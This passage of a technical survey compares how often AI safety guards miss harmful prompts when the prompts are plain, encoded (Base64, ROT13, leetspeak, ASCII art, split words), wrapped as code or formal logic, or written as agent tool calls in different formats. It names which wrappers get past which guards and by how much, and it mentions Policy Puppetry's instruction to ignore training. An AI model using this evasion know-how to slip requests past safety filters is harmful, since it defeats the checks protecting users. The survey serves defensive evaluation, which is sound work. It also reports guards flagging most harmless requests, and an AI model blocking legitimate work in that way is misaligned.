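Results on direct requests are closer to the earlier ones. The five guards with the best overall recall caught 99% or 100% of the 103 HarmBench requests. Four of them also caught all 154 requests from StrongREJECT, another set of forbidden prompts, but Qwen3Guard caught only 55%. Harsh and colleagues suggest a bias specific to that dataset, but this mostly restates the result. A guard with high average recall can still miss many requests of a particular kind.

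Harsh and colleagues rank Qwen3Guard first because it has the best recall, and they argue that missing harmful content is worse than flagging something harmless. But Qwen3Guard flags 46% of safe texts, which would make it unusable in most products, and it falls to tenth place if controversial items count as safe. The 46% probably overstates the problem for ordinary chat, since all the safe texts come from the same toxicity collection and some must lie just under the cutoff, but it is still high enough that a recommendation should mention it.

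### ShieldGemma

ShieldGemma's own paper uses F1 as its main metric, so the miss rates here come from other people's tests. One is the 55% above. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (Young, 2025) provides others, from a test of ten open guards on 1,445 prompts. In that test, the 2B version of ShieldGemma missed 55% of the harmful prompts and flagged 6% of the harmless ones. The larger 9B version missed 68% and flagged 4%.

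About three quarters of Young's harmful prompts are jailbreak attempts that people had posted online. These are written in ordinary language but are not plain requests, so these rates are probably higher than they would be for plain requests. The two 55% figures come from very different datasets and match by coincidence.

ShieldGemma is also hard to test fairly. Liu, Huang and colleagues left it out of their study because it checks one policy at a time and its policies didn't match those of the public datasets. If a request falls outside the policies a tester supplies, a miss is a gap in coverage and gives little evidence of whether the guard could interpret the request. Results also depend on the wording around the request. When Young tried seven prompt templates on the 2B version, its overall accuracy ranged from 48.6% to 69.3%, while Qwen3Guard's varied by only 1 point. Changing the template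 between the plain and wrapped prompts could easily affect ShieldGemma's results more than the wrapper does.

### Commercial services

Tuzhykov (2026), in *SITO*, tested Tuteliq Detect, a commercial service that screens messages on platforms with young users. The 1,410 English test messages covered fraud, money-mule recruitment, social engineering, romance scams, gambling harm and bullying. The service missed 11.4% of the harmful messages and flagged 1.3% of the harmless ones. The harmless messages were deliberately difficult to classify. Many, such as a bank's genuine warning about fraud, shared a topic and vocabulary with the harmful ones.

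These are messages between people, so the result is only a rough guide to how a commercial guard handles requests to an AI system. The vendor, Tuteliq, engaged the company that commissioned and paid for the study. Tuteliq also supplied free access and its own test software. Tuzhykov states that Tuteliq could correct factual errors in the manuscript but had no editorial control.

The gambling results are the most useful for anyone running a similar test. Tuteliq returns a risk score and a recommended action, and Tuzhykov counted a message as flagged only if the service recommended acting on it. By that rule, Tuteliq missed 14.4% of the harmful gambling messages. Yet every harmful gambling message had a higher risk score than every harmless one, so a suitable threshold on the score would have caught them all with no false alarms. The misses came from how the service converted scores into actions,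 which a developer may be able to fix with a new threshold. A tester who saves only the final verdict can't distinguish this fault from a failure to recognise the harm.

The miss rate also depended on who was speaking. Across all the languages in the study, the service missed 5% of messages from perpetrators but 36% of third-party reports of ongoing harm. Tuzhykov had not used the vendor's special settings for such reports.

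A commercial baseline can change quickly. In three identical runs on the same release, the decision on 3.2% of messages differed at least once. A run on the next day's release missed 5.7% of harmful messages across all languages, down from 9.5% in the last of the three runs, while false positives rose from 1.6% to 2.4%. In that run the service also received the type of conversation each message came from, but Tuzhykov attributes most of the improvement to the new release.

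Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking guardrail models for safety, refusal, and latency* compares OpenAI's moderation service directly with open guards, including Llama Guard, WildGuard, Qwen3Guard and ShieldGemma. It covers 7,232 prompts from WildGuardTest, ToxicChat and XSTest, and charts both recall and the share of safe prompts that each guard allows. NVIDIA was a partner in the work and the comparison includes several of its guards, although Artificial Analysis describes the analysis as independent.

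The headline scores weight the three datasets equally, so XSTest's 450 prompts count as much as ToxicChat's 5,083. More than half of the XSTest prompts are safe questions containing alarming words, which makes false alarms look more common than they would be in everyday use. The results for each dataset are therefore a better baseline than the average. ShieldGemma's result is harder to interpret because Artificial Analysis wrote a single policy for it that is broader than the four it was designed for.

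None of these comparisons includes Microsoft's or AWS's filters. Young left out commercial services because their terms restrict adversarial testing, and Liu, Huang and colleagues left them out because the services' scores are hard to interpret as probabilities. A customer of either company will probably need to measure the plain-text baseline using their own account, within the terms of service.

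### Prompts the guard has not seen

Young also wrote 145 new prompts to see whether results on public datasets carry over to unfamiliar requests. The table compares accuracy on these with accuracy on 1,300 prompts from public sources.

| Guard | Public prompts | New prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 91.0% | 33.8% |
| WildGuard 7B | 87.1% | 41.5% |
| ShieldGemma 2B | 66.2% | 27.6% |
| Llama Guard 3, 1B | 60.9% | 51.0% |
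| Granite Guardian 3.2, 5B (IBM) | 56.2% | 49.7% |
| Llama Guard 3, 8B | 51.1% | 24.8% |

Accuracy also counts correct verdicts on harmless prompts, and the public part has about 500 of these while the new part has only 10. Excluding the harmless prompts changes little for Qwen3Guard. By the paper's totals, it flagged about 90% of the harmful prompts in the public part and between 29% and 36% of those in the new part.

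One explanation is that Qwen3Guard saw some of the public prompts, or close relatives of them, during training. Young considers this possible but not provable from the data. The new prompts also differ in kind. Many present a harmful aim as business or academic research, and some are hardly harmful. The published examples include a plea for a late refund and the question "What household chemicals should never be mixed together?" Young labels 135 of the 145 prompts as ones a guard should refuse. A guard is arguably right to pass a refund request, so part of the fall from 91.0% to 33.8% may come from the labels.

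Young concludes that guards should be judged mainly by the gap between their results on public and new prompts, and on that measure Granite Guardian 3.2 and the small Llama Guard 3 do best. But both guards also got more than a third of the harmless prompts in the full test wrong, and a guard that flags a lot will do well on a set where it should flag nearly everything. Granite Guardian's result is also uncertain because it answered the prompt instead of giving a verdict in 11.1% of cases. Young reports in one place that this guard let through 12.5% of harmful prompts and in another that it failed on about half. Responses without a clear verdict may account for the difference.

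The Tuteliq study contains a smaller sign of the same problem. Language models wrote all its messages, and the service caught 93.6% of the harmful ones written by Claude and 89.5% of those by Gemini. Tuzhykov kept messages written by Qwen out of the main set as a check, and the service caught only 19 of the 28 harmful ones, or 68%. With so few messages, the true rate could be from about 49% to 82%, but that whole range is below the rates for Claude and Gemini.

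A published plain-text figure is therefore a poor substitute for testing the same requests in plain text. Suppose a tester writes new requests, puts them into JSON and measures a recall of 35%, compared with a published plain-text figure of 90%. The JSON may not explain any of the 55-point gap, because a guard that behaves as Qwen3Guard did in Young's test might have caught only 35% of those requests in plain English too.

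A low baseline can also hide the effect of wrapping. If a guard that catches 34% of plain requests and one that catches 99% both miss every wrapped request, their recall drops by 34 and 99 points respectively, so the weaker guard looks more robust.

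## Measured miss rates on ciphers and text encodings

Measured miss rates on encoded prompts range from under 1% to 100%. The two lowest rates are misleading because the systems that achieved them also flagged most harmless encoded prompts. The most detailed figures come from two benchmarks, BELLS and BELLS-O, by researchers at CeSIA, a French AI safety centre, and their collaborators. Neither benchmark tested the best-known harm classifiers (Llama Guard, ShieldGemma, WildGuard and Qwen3Guard) on encoded prompts.

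### The first BELLS benchmark

*The Bitter Lesson of Misuse Detection* (Mariaccia, Segerie and Dorn, 2025) tested eleven systems on plain and altered prompts in January and February 2025. Five were specialised tools: Lakera Guard, Protect AI's LLM Guard, Meta's Prompt Guard, WhyLabs' LangKit and NVIDIA's NeMo. NeMo is only partly specialised, since it puts a detailed prompt around a general model, GPT-3.5. The other six were general models used as judges and instructed to answer 1 for harmful and 0 for benign. Newer models have since replaced all six.

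The altered prompts fall into three families:

- syntactic changes to the characters, such as Base64, ROT13, reversed text and inserted symbols (548 harmful prompts);
- narrative templates, such as role-play and nested stories (3,557);
- generative attacks, in which one language model keeps rewriting a request until another answers it (60).

Encodings belong to the first of three families, which Mariaccia and colleagues weighted at about 19%, 70% and 11%. That family therefore has little influence on their headline "adversarial detection rate", which mostly measures how well a system spots stories and role-play.

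Two column headings in the paper's main results table also appear to be swapped. The table lists LLM Guard as catching 79.9% of plain harmful prompts and 0.2% of altered ones, while CeSIA's *BELLS Leaderboard* gives the reverse. The paper's breakdown by type of harm, which covers only plain prompts, is consistent with the leaderboard, since LLM Guard caught nothing in nine of the eleven categories and 3.3% in the other two. Mistral Large's results also suggest a swap, because its average across the categories is 86%, which fits the 87.0% in one column and not the 64.4% in the other.

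The table below uses the corrected headings and shows miss rates converted from detection rates. The last column has entries only for the five systems whose syntactic results CeSIA gives in words.

| System | Plain prompts missed | All altered prompts missed | Recall drop, points | Syntactic changes missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 13.4% | 13.2% | −0.2 | |
| Grok 2 | 16.0% | 11.0% | −5.0 | 27.6% |
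| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 21.4% | 10.4% | −11.0 | 18.3% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 19.3% | 17.3% | −2.0 | |
| DeepSeek V3 | 23.6% | 39.5% | 15.9 | |
| Mistral Large | 13.0% | 35.6% | 22.6 | |
| NeMo | 13.8% | 20.5% | 6.7 | 1.7% |
| Lakera Guard | 33.5% | 22.2% | −11.3 | |
| LLM Guard | 99.8% | 20.1% | −79.7 | |
| LangKit | 76.4% | 45.1% | −31.3 | 82.9% |
| Prompt Guard | 95.1% | 45.5% | −49.6 | 99.3% |

These numbers are approximate. Under the published weights, LangKit's results on narrative and syntactic prompts alone would give it an overall detection rate of at least 59%, but the reported total is 54.9%. The paper also does not report paired verdicts, so the comparison is between averages over sets of different sizes.

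### Why a recall drop can be negative

LLM Guard's recall rose by almost 80 points when the prompts were altered. It is a jailbreak detector, so a blunt harmful question contains little for it to detect, but a role-play template triggers it. According to CeSIA, LLM Guard also flagged 80% of harmless requests after alteration, the same rate as for harmful ones. The flags therefore depended on the template and hardly at all on whether the request was harmful.

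An average over several kinds of alteration can hide a tool's failure on encodings. Prompt Guard's recall rose by about 50 points overall, but on syntactic changes alone it fell from 4.9% to 0.7%, meaning that the tool missed more than 99% of those prompts. Mariaccia and colleagues report that LLM Guard also failed on basic changes such as Base64 and hexadecimal, while catching some much more elaborate attacks.

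NeMo did best on syntactic changes, missing 1.7% of harmful requests, but it may have been reacting to the strangeness of the text. It flagged harmful requests 68 percentage points more often than harmless ones on plain prompts, but only 7 points more often on altered prompts. GPT-4's gap shrank much less, from 83 points to 54. CeSIA's figures for these gaps pool all three families of changes, so they don't show how often NeMo flags harmless Base64 strings.

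### BELLS-O's encoded prompts

The successor benchmark, BELLS-O, is much better designed for this question. Waibl and colleagues altered each of 720 base prompts, 620 harmful and 100 harmless, in nine ways. After they discarded 74 faulty translations, 6,406 altered prompts remained. Each kind of alteration therefore has its own harmless controls and is tested on nearly the same requests as the others.

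The benchmark covers 33 systems, but only 19 were tested on the altered prompts. Waibl and colleagues ran each specialised tool only on its main purpose, so this part excludes the harm classifiers. The 19 are 14 general models and five dedicated detectors: Lakera Guard, LLM Guard, PIGuard (an open detector of prompt injections) and two sizes of Meta's Prompt Guard 2. The newest general model, GPT-5.4, dates from March 2026.

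One of the nine alterations, "encoding", rotates through Base64, ROT13 and leetspeak, using one scheme per prompt. The paper's definition also lists Morse code and Braille. Another, "structural obfuscation", puts the request inside JSON, XML or Markdown. A third, the adversarial suffix, leaves the English sentence intact and adds a string of nonsense words. Few systems flag harmless prompts with a suffix, so the suffix results are a useful stand-in for plain-text results on the same requests in the same run.

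The table gives the share of harmful prompts each system missed and the share of harmless prompts it flagged, sorted by miss rate on encoded text.

| System | Suffix: missed | Encoding: missed | Encoding: harmless flagged | Structure: missed | Structure: harmless flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 9.9% | 0.5% | 92% | 4.0% | 20% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 22.8% | 2.1% | 81% | 11.5% | 27% |
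| Grok 4.1 Fast | 8.7% | 5.6% | 27% | 6.6% | 16% |
| GPT-5.2 | 5.5% | 6.1% | 0% | 3.5% | 48% |
| GPT-5-nano | 5.5% | 6.4% | 2% | 2.4% | 59% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 6.9% | 6.6% | 0% | 1.8% | 71% |
| GPT-5.4 | 9.7% | 8.5% | 2% | 5.3% | 25% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 4.9% | 8.7% | 0% | 3.4% | 46% |
| PIGuard | 51.5% | 20.5% | 79% | 0.0% | 100% |
| Ministral 3B | 4.7% | 22.3% | 66% | 0.3% | 78% |
| Lakera Guard | 7.6% | 25.0% | 58% | 0.0% | 100% |
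| gpt-oss-20b | 16.5% | 26.1% | 0% | 8.7% | 46% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 23.4% | 32.2% | 0% | 19.0% | 6% |
| LLM Guard | 99.2% | 45.3% | 43% | 10.6% | 82% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 9.8% | 47.3% | 7% | 2.7% | 41% |
| Ministral 14B | 18.1% | 69.8% | 24% | 3.2% | 48% |
| GPT-5-mini | 8.2% | 71.0% | 1% | 7.1% | 1% |
| Prompt Guard 2, 86M | 89.7% | 100% | 0% | 47.1% | 37% |
| Prompt Guard 2, 22M | 90.0% | 100% | 0% | 61.8% | 33% |

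The margin of error is about 4 points either way for misses and up to 10 points for false alarms. All these results come from a single run.

### Which systems could read the encodings

Five systems (GPT-5.2, GPT-5-nano, Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-5.4 and gpt-oss-120b) missed fewer than 10% of encoded harmful prompts and flagged at most 2% of encoded harmless ones. These miss rates were within 4 percentage points of the same systems' miss rates with the suffix, so encoding a request made little difference on average.

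Claude Sonnet 4.5 has the lowest miss rate, at 0.5%, but it flagged 92% of the harmless encoded prompts. It ranks fifteenth of 19 by the gap between the share of harmful prompts flagged and the share of harmless ones flagged. PIGuard ranks even lower because it flagged 79.5% of the harmful prompts and 79% of the harmless ones.

The Claude results also need care because they combine the model's verdicts with the effects of Anthropic's own safety classifiers, which sometimes stop a reply before the model has given a verdict. Waibl and colleagues count each such stop as a harmful verdict. Leaving the stops out lowers Sonnet 4.6's average false-positive rate across the jailbreak datasets from 14.4% to 3.5%. The paper doesn't give this correction separately for encoded prompts, so it is unclear how much of the 81% comes from the model. For a developer using Sonnet 4.6 as a judge through Anthropic's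 service, the flags are a problem whether they come from the model or the classifiers.

The largest failures among general models are harder to explain, because size and price are evidently poor guides to whether a model can judge encoded text. GPT-5-mini missed 8.2% of harmful prompts with a suffix and 71.0% in encoded form, a recall drop of 63 points, while the recall of the smaller and cheaper GPT-5-nano hardly changed. Ministral 14B's recall fell by 52 points and the smaller Ministral 3B's by only 18. But Ministral 3B also flagged 66% of the harmless encoded prompts, so little of its apparent advantage reflects better judgment.

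The test conditions may have contributed to the misses. Waibl and colleagues set each model's reasoning to its lowest level, or turned it off, and allowed only a very short reply that had to begin with the verdict. The models therefore couldn't write out the decoded sentence before judging it. GPT-5-mini might do much better if it could, but BELLS-O doesn't test this, and the checks would be slower and more expensive.

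The suffix is an imperfect baseline. For some of the systems, the paper also reports results on ordinary prompts by origin, which allows a closer match to the requests behind the altered set. On these plain prompts, Mistral Large 3's recall is about 90%. It drops 37 points on encodings, almost the same as when the suffix is the baseline. Claude Haiku 4.5's recall is about 62% on the plain prompts and 77% with the suffix, so its recall on encodings is 9 points lower than with the suffix but 6 points higher than on plain prompts.

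Small differences between the plain and altered results don't mean much, because the plain prompts include 60 hate-speech items that the altered set leaves out, and the two sets of results come from separate runs. GPT-5.2's detection of plain prompts had also fallen by 4.3 points in about six months, for reasons that Waibl and colleagues couldn't identify. These effects are far too small to explain a drop of 37 points.

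### What one rate for three encodings hides

BELLS-O reports a single rate for the three encodings combined, with no breakdown, so a developer can't tell which of them a guard misses. If each encoding made up a third of the prompts, a system that caught every leetspeak prompt and no others would have a recall of 33%. GPT-5-mini's recall was 29.0% and Ministral 14B's was 30.2%. Both results could come from catching most leetspeak prompts and hardly any of the others, or from weak performance on all three encodings.

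Both versions of Prompt Guard 2 caught none of the 620 harmful prompts in this category, so their pooled miss rate of 100% also holds for each encoding, including leetspeak. They flagged none of the 100 harmless prompts either. The earlier Prompt Guard had much the same result on encoded text in the first BELLS test.

BELLS-O also has no answering model behind the guards, so its rates don't show how many harmful answers would have followed.

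### Structural obfuscation

For structural obfuscation, the median miss rate was 4% of harmful prompts, and the median false-alarm rate was 46% of harmless prompts. For encodings, the medians were 22% and 2%.

The likely cause is the wrapper around the request. The category includes Policy Puppetry, an attack that the security company HiddenLayer described, and the paper's example is an XML document written as a policy update, with an instruction to the model to ignore its earlier training. Many systems would flag such a document whatever request it contained. Lakera Guard and PIGuard flagged every prompt in the category, both harmful and harmless, so their perfect recall doesn't show that they can find a harmful request inside structured data.

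GPT-5-mini, which did poorly on encodings, had the best balance here, missing 7.1% of harmful prompts and flagging 1% of harmless ones. Claude Haiku 4.5 also raised few false alarms, but it missed 19% of harmful prompts. The paper reports JSON, XML and Markdown together and doesn't separate wrappers that contain hostile instructions from those that don't, so its figures can't be used as miss rates for ordinary JSON records.

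### ASCII art, split words and stacked changes

The median system caught only 11.6% of harmful prompts written in ASCII art, which draws each letter out of symbols, and 17 of the 19 systems caught less than half. The other two, LLM Guard and PIGuard, caught 100% and 90%, but they also flagged 100% and 88% of the harmless ASCII art. GPT-5.2 missed 88.4% of the harmful ASCII art prompts, compared with only 6.1% of encoded prompts. Waibl and colleagues drew the entire prompt in ASCII art, whereas an earlier published attack drew only the sensitive words. Drawing the whole prompt may well make it harder for the answering model to read too.

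A milder change, which Waibl and colleagues call TokenBreak, inserts stray characters into the sensitive words or splits them up. It targets how a classifier divides text into tokens, the short pieces that a language model processes. The general models missed a median of 9% of harmful requests and raised almost no false alarms. The dedicated detectors missed a median of 62% and flagged 51% of the harmless versions. Most of the English sentence was still readable, so unreadable text can't fully explain the detectors' failures.

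To test attacks that combine several changes, Waibl and colleagues used a second dataset, BET, which builds prompts from 148 components, including encodings, fictional settings and changes of tense. The general models didn't miss more harmful prompts when more components were combined. Their median detection rate was 85% with one component and 89% with three or more, but false alarms rose from 3% to 23%. This evidence is limited because all 8,233 harmful prompts come from ten base requests and all 836 harmless ones from a single sentence. BET's results also don't separate encodings from the other components.

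### Decoding the text first

A program can decode Base64 before the guard sees the prompt. An ablation of Reflex-Guard, published in August 2026, measured the effect of this step by removing it. Recall on 100 Base64 prompts was 7% without decoding and 100% with it. Given the small sample, true recall is probably below 14% without decoding and above 96% with it.

The size of the improvement suggests that unreadable characters caused nearly all the misses, because the guard had no trouble once the text was decoded. The improvement doesn't show how the guard handles schemes that the decoder doesn't recognise, such as ASCII art, which no simple rule can turn back into a sentence.

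Decoding can only bring a guard up to its recall on plain text. Prompt Guard 2 caught about 10% of BELLS-O's harmful prompts when the English sentence was intact, so it would still miss about 90% with a perfect decoder. LLM Guard would probably get worse, because decoding would remove the odd-looking text that seems to trigger it. It caught 54.7% of the encoded prompts but only 0.8% of those with a suffix. A developer who adds a decoder to a jailbreak detector may therefore want to check both the original and decoded text.

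### Miss rates by guard and encoding

The table gives miss rates for specialised guards, and the BELLS-O table above covers the general models. "Mixed encodings" is a single BELLS-O category covering several encodings, and "syntactic changes" is a broader category from the first BELLS benchmark. Plain-text rates come from BELLS-O where it measured them and otherwise from BELLS. An empty cell means that there is no figure in either benchmark or in the Reflex-Guard ablation.

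| Guard | Plain text | Base64 alone | Mixed encodings | Syntactic changes | Split words | ASCII art |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard 8B, strict | 5% | | | | | |
| WildGuard | 8% | | | | | |
| OpenAI moderation | 26% | | | | | |
| Llama Guard 4 | 30% | | | | | |
| Microsoft text analysis | 47% | | | | | |
| ShieldGemma 2B | 82% | | | | | |
| Reflex-Guard, no decoding | | 93% | | | | |
| Reflex-Guard, with decoding | | 0% | | | | |
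| Lakera Guard | 10% | | 25% | | 6% | 57% |
| PIGuard | | | 21% | | 61% | 10% |
| LLM Guard | 99.8% | | 45% | | 62% | 0% |
| Prompt Guard 2, 86M | | | 100% | | 82% | 100% |
| Prompt Guard 2, 22M | | | 100% | | 98% | 100% |
| Prompt Guard (first version) | 95% | | | 99% | | |
| LangKit | 76% | | | 83% | | |
| NeMo with GPT-3.5 | 14% | | | 2% | | |

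## Measured miss rates on programming code, JSON and mathematical notation

Researchers have run paired tests of five guards on requests written as code, and of one guard on requests written as formal logic. Four of the five caught almost every request in plain English but missed about 70% of the same requests in code. The fifth, Llama Guard 3, missed 6% in either form, but it flagged most of the harmless requests in code. No paired test of a guard on users' prompts appears to have been published for JSON, pseudo-code or set notation, or for ShieldGemma and the commercial moderation services in any of these formats.

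### Code and formal logic

Zhang, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *0%, 45%, or 99%*, placed WildGuard in front of two open models that accept text and images, then sent them 100 harmful requests from HarmBench in different forms. For the code version, a fixed template turned each request into a programming exercise. For the logic version, a language model rewrote each request as a formal logic problem with predicates, quantifiers and a statement to prove. The system returned a fixed refusal message whenever WildGuard blocked a prompt, so the researchers could count blocks exactly without a judge model.

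| What WildGuard received | Flagged, out of 100 | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|
| Plain request | 98 | 2% |
| Same request as code | 28 | 72% |
| Same request as formal logic | 30 | 70% |

WildGuard's recall dropped by 70 points on code and 68 on logic. Its recall on code was 28% across 100 requests, so the true figure is probably between 20% and 37%. The researchers collected the results twice, with both answering models, and got 28% every time, but this adds little evidence because WildGuard was judging identical text.

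In *Blind, Not Weak*, an overlapping team (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested more guards with the same code template. The five guards were WildGuard, Llama Guard 3, Qwen3Guard, ThinkGuard (which reasons before giving a verdict) and GuardReasoner-VL (which also reads images). On average, they flagged 97.4% of the plain requests and 43.4% of the same requests written as code.

The guards behind that average differed widely. Llama Guard 3 flagged 94% of the requests both in plain English and in code. If the average gives each guard equal weight, the other four flagged an average of 98% in plain English and 31% in code. For each of these four, the drop was far too large to be due to chance.

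Llama Guard 3 looks much less robust once harmless requests are included. It flagged 10% of them in plain English and 61% in code. The gap between the shares of harmful and harmless requests it flagged therefore shrank from 84 percentage points to 33, which suggests that the template itself triggered some of the flags. According to Zhang, Wang and colleagues, none of the other four guards had this problem.

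The 61% rate is probably higher than it would be in ordinary traffic, because the harmless requests came from OR-Bench-Hard, a collection of requests chosen for looking harmful. In Zhang, Guan and colleagues' tests on plain English, Llama Guard 3 flagged 10% of requests from this collection but only 1% of more ordinary harmless ones. WildGuard flagged 78% and 13%, respectively. Neither comparison gives the rate for ordinary harmless requests in code, which a developer of a coding assistant would need.

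All the results on code come from one template that attackers use to get around safety training. It surrounds the request with a lot of extra program text. A guard might more easily catch a short function with the whole request in an English comment. The 70-point drop is therefore good evidence that a code wrapper can get harmful requests past WildGuard, but a poor estimate of the drop for code in general.

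The logic results raise a different doubt, because rewriting a request can make it less harmful. The answering models' responses provide a partial check. One of the two models gave a harmful answer to 31 of the 70 logic prompts that WildGuard missed, so the harm evidently survived the rewrite in those cases. Some of the other 39 may also have been harmful, since a model can refuse a harmful request or fail to understand it.

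### What happened to the requests the guard missed

The table shows the share of requests that received a harmful answer in Zhang, Guan and colleagues' test, with and without WildGuard.

| Answering model and format | Without a guard | With WildGuard |
|---|---|---|
| InternVL3-8B, code | 57% | 48% |
| Pixtral-12B, code | 60% | 44% |
| InternVL3-8B, formal logic | 39% | 25% |
| Pixtral-12B, formal logic | 51% | 31% |

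WildGuard missed 72% of the harmful requests written as code, whichever model it was paired with. It produced fewer than half of the refusals that users of the combined system would have seen on these requests, and the models themselves produced the rest.

These percentages are less certain than the counts of blocked prompts because they depend on a judge model. In a related experiment, four judges scored the same responses to code prompts, and the resulting attack success rates differed by a factor of two to four. Some judges counted an unfinished program with no harmful details as a harmful answer, while others did not.

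The same study demonstrates a testing mistake that would hide the guard's misses. Test software often stores the plain request next to the wrapped one. If it sends the plain version to the guard and the wrapped version to the answering model, WildGuard appears to catch 98% of the code requests. Zhang, Guan and colleagues examined the code of several other projects and found records that make this mistake easy, but they found no published figure that the mistake had inflated. A tester can rule out the mistake by saving the exact text the guard receives.

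### Restating code in plain English

Decoding Base64 before the guard judged a request raised one guard's recall from 7% to 100%, as described in the previous section, but a similar step did not work for code. Zhang, Wang and colleagues asked the answering model, which had 7 or 8 billion parameters, to restate each wrapped request in plain language before the guard judged it. The guards flagged only 18% to 27% of the restated code requests. WildGuard's recall barely changed, from 28% to 27%, and Llama Guard 3's fell from 94% to 21%.

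The answering model recovered the original request in only 3% to 4% of cases, although the template contains every word of it. The guards were therefore mostly judging bad restatements, which is the simplest explanation for most of the misses. The researchers conclude that turning code into prose removes a signal the guard relies on, and that may be part of the explanation for Llama Guard 3. These small models decoded this template poorly, and the result leaves open how much a better decoder would help.

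### JSON, pseudo-code and set notation

The nearest published result for JSON is BELLS-O's mixed "structural obfuscation" category, which can't supply a miss rate for ordinary JSON records.

*HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) describes a guard whose training data includes both harmful and harmless requests wrapped in JSON, XML and code blocks, so that the wrapper doesn't indicate the correct verdict. This is a sensible precaution against false alarms like those Llama Guard 3 raised on code. A buyer would still need test results for each format, because training on JSON doesn't guarantee good performance on it.

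The evidence on pseudo-code is about models' answers, not users' requests. *Tutoring Large Language Models to be Domain-adaptive, Precise and Safe* (2026) compared harmful answers in pseudo-code with harmful answers in ordinary text from several open models in the Llama 2, Mistral and Mixtral families. A scoring model rated the pseudo-code answers as more harmful on every topic and with all three prompting methods. This is a reason to test output guards on pseudo-code, but it doesn't show how often they would miss harmful answers in that form.

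The available results on set notation mostly measure whether models answer harmful requests. Zhang, Guan and colleagues had a set-theory version of their requests but did not run it through the guards. Zhang, Wang and colleagues included a set-theory version among their eleven attacks, but their main results combine all eleven. They cite earlier work in which formal logic and set theory got harmful answers from models about equally often. WildGuard's 70% miss rate on logic can therefore serve only as a reasonable first guess for set notation.

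Zhang, Guan and colleagues provide some indirect evidence about commercial filtering. They sent HarmBench requests, wrapped as code or logic, to Claude Sonnet 4.6 through Anthropic's service. None of the code versions produced a harmful answer, but 46% to 52% of the logic versions did. They attribute the code result to Anthropic's content filter. If a filter also checked the logic prompts, it let through at least those that received harmful answers. However, HarmBench covers a wide range of harms, and some of these requests may fall outside the filter's policy. The test also had no plain-text figure for the filter alone, so the drop in recall can't be calculated.

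### One tool call in four forms

The most carefully controlled comparison of formats tests guards for AI agents, which act by calling tools such as a calendar or a payment system. The guard judges each call before the agent carries it out. Demirkiran and Ernstberger compared verdicts on the same call in four forms, which would look roughly like this for a restaurant booking:

| Form | Example |
|---|---|
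| JSON | `{"tool": "book_table", "guests": 2}` |
| Python | `book_table(guests=2)` |
| Shell command | `book-table --guests 2` |
| Prose | "I will now reserve a table for 2 guests." |

The user's request, the agent's earlier steps and the correct verdict stayed the same, so the test measures how the way an action is written affects the guard's verdict. The results don't cover harmful user prompts written as code, because the guard can usually still read the user's request in ordinary English.

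The table gives results for AgentDojo, a benchmark in which an attacker plants malicious instructions in material the agent reads. This test used 352 harmful steps and 868 harmless ones. The first two columns show the change in verdicts minus the change under a placebo, in percentage points. The last two are raw counts for the shell version, so they include some random changes.

| Guard | Changed, Python | Changed, shell | Harmful steps newly missed | Harmless steps newly blocked |
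|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safiron | 9.7 | 43.1 | 3 | 411 |
| ShieldAgent | 14.4 | 22.5 | 0 | 268 |
| AgentDoG | 10.8 | 18.8 | 0 | 259 |
| TS-Guard | 5.1 | 15.6 | 3 | 196 |
| StepGuard | 1.2 | 1.1 | 1 | 17 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 2.6 | 2.6 | 9 | 36 |
| Nemotron 3.5 Lightning | 1.2 | 1.8 | 1 | 31 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 1 | 30 |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0 | 0 |

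The first five are specialised guards for agents, and the others are general models used as judges. Four of the specialised guards changed many verdicts under the shell form, but almost none of the changes were new misses.

TS-Guard is a good example of why a flip rate is not a loss of recall. Its verdict changed on 237 of the 1,220 steps, or 19.4%, which is 15.6 points more than under the placebo. From the published rates, those 237 changes break down as follows:

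- 196 harmless steps that it newly blocked;
- 12 harmless steps that it newly allowed;
- 26 harmful steps that it newly caught;
- 3 harmful steps that it newly missed.

TS-Guard's recall rose by 6.6 points, but its false-positive rate rose from 7.8% to 29%. No guard in the table had lower overall recall on AgentDojo with Python or shell than with JSON. For these guards, the main problem with the change in format was that they blocked more legitimate work.

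The false alarms were even worse on ASB, which Demirkiran and Ernstberger call TS-Guard's home benchmark. Over 4,826 steps, the shell form raised TS-Guard's false-positive rate by 37.8 points and its recall by only 1.5 points.

On AgentHarm, where the user's own request is malicious, most of the specialised guards changed fewer verdicts. TS-Guard's false-positive rate still rose by 12.6 points, with no change in recall. Gemini 3.8 Flash had no changes on AgentDojo, but on AgentHarm the shell form raised its false-positive rate by 3.4 points. Nemotron's false-positive rate fell by 5.8 points, with almost the same recall.

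StepGuard comes from the same research group as TS-Guard, yet the shell form hardly affected it. Its training data included different actions in the same context, which may have taught it to focus on what an action does. It also received the tool name and arguments as a separate record, while TS-Guard read the step as text. But three other guards that received such records were unstable, so the record alone can't explain StepGuard's result. Demirkiran and Ernstberger say that five specialised guards are too few to identify the cause.

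The three least stable guards, Safiron, ShieldAgent and AgentDoG, normally judge plans or whole sequences of actions, and the researchers had to adapt them to judge single steps. Even with JSON, Safiron caught only 31% of the harmful AgentDojo steps, and AgentDoG blocked 63% of the harmless ones. The three guards' results are evidence of instability but only weak evidence of how they would perform in their intended use.

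Prose had the smallest effect overall. The guards that accept free text stayed within about 3 points of the placebo, while the four that require a tool name and arguments couldn't process it. Some general models reacted more to a change in content than to any change in format. Removing the agent's explanation of what it was doing changed Llama 4 Maverick's verdicts 8.7 points more often than the placebo did, compared with 2.6 for the shell form.

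Demirkiran and Ernstberger wrote a program of about forty lines that converts the Python or shell version back to JSON, which restores the guard's original input and therefore its original verdict. This works because their own software produced the commands in a fixed, reversible style. An agent's own scripts may contain loops, variables or several actions at once, which the program could not reduce to a single JSON call.

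### Requests about code

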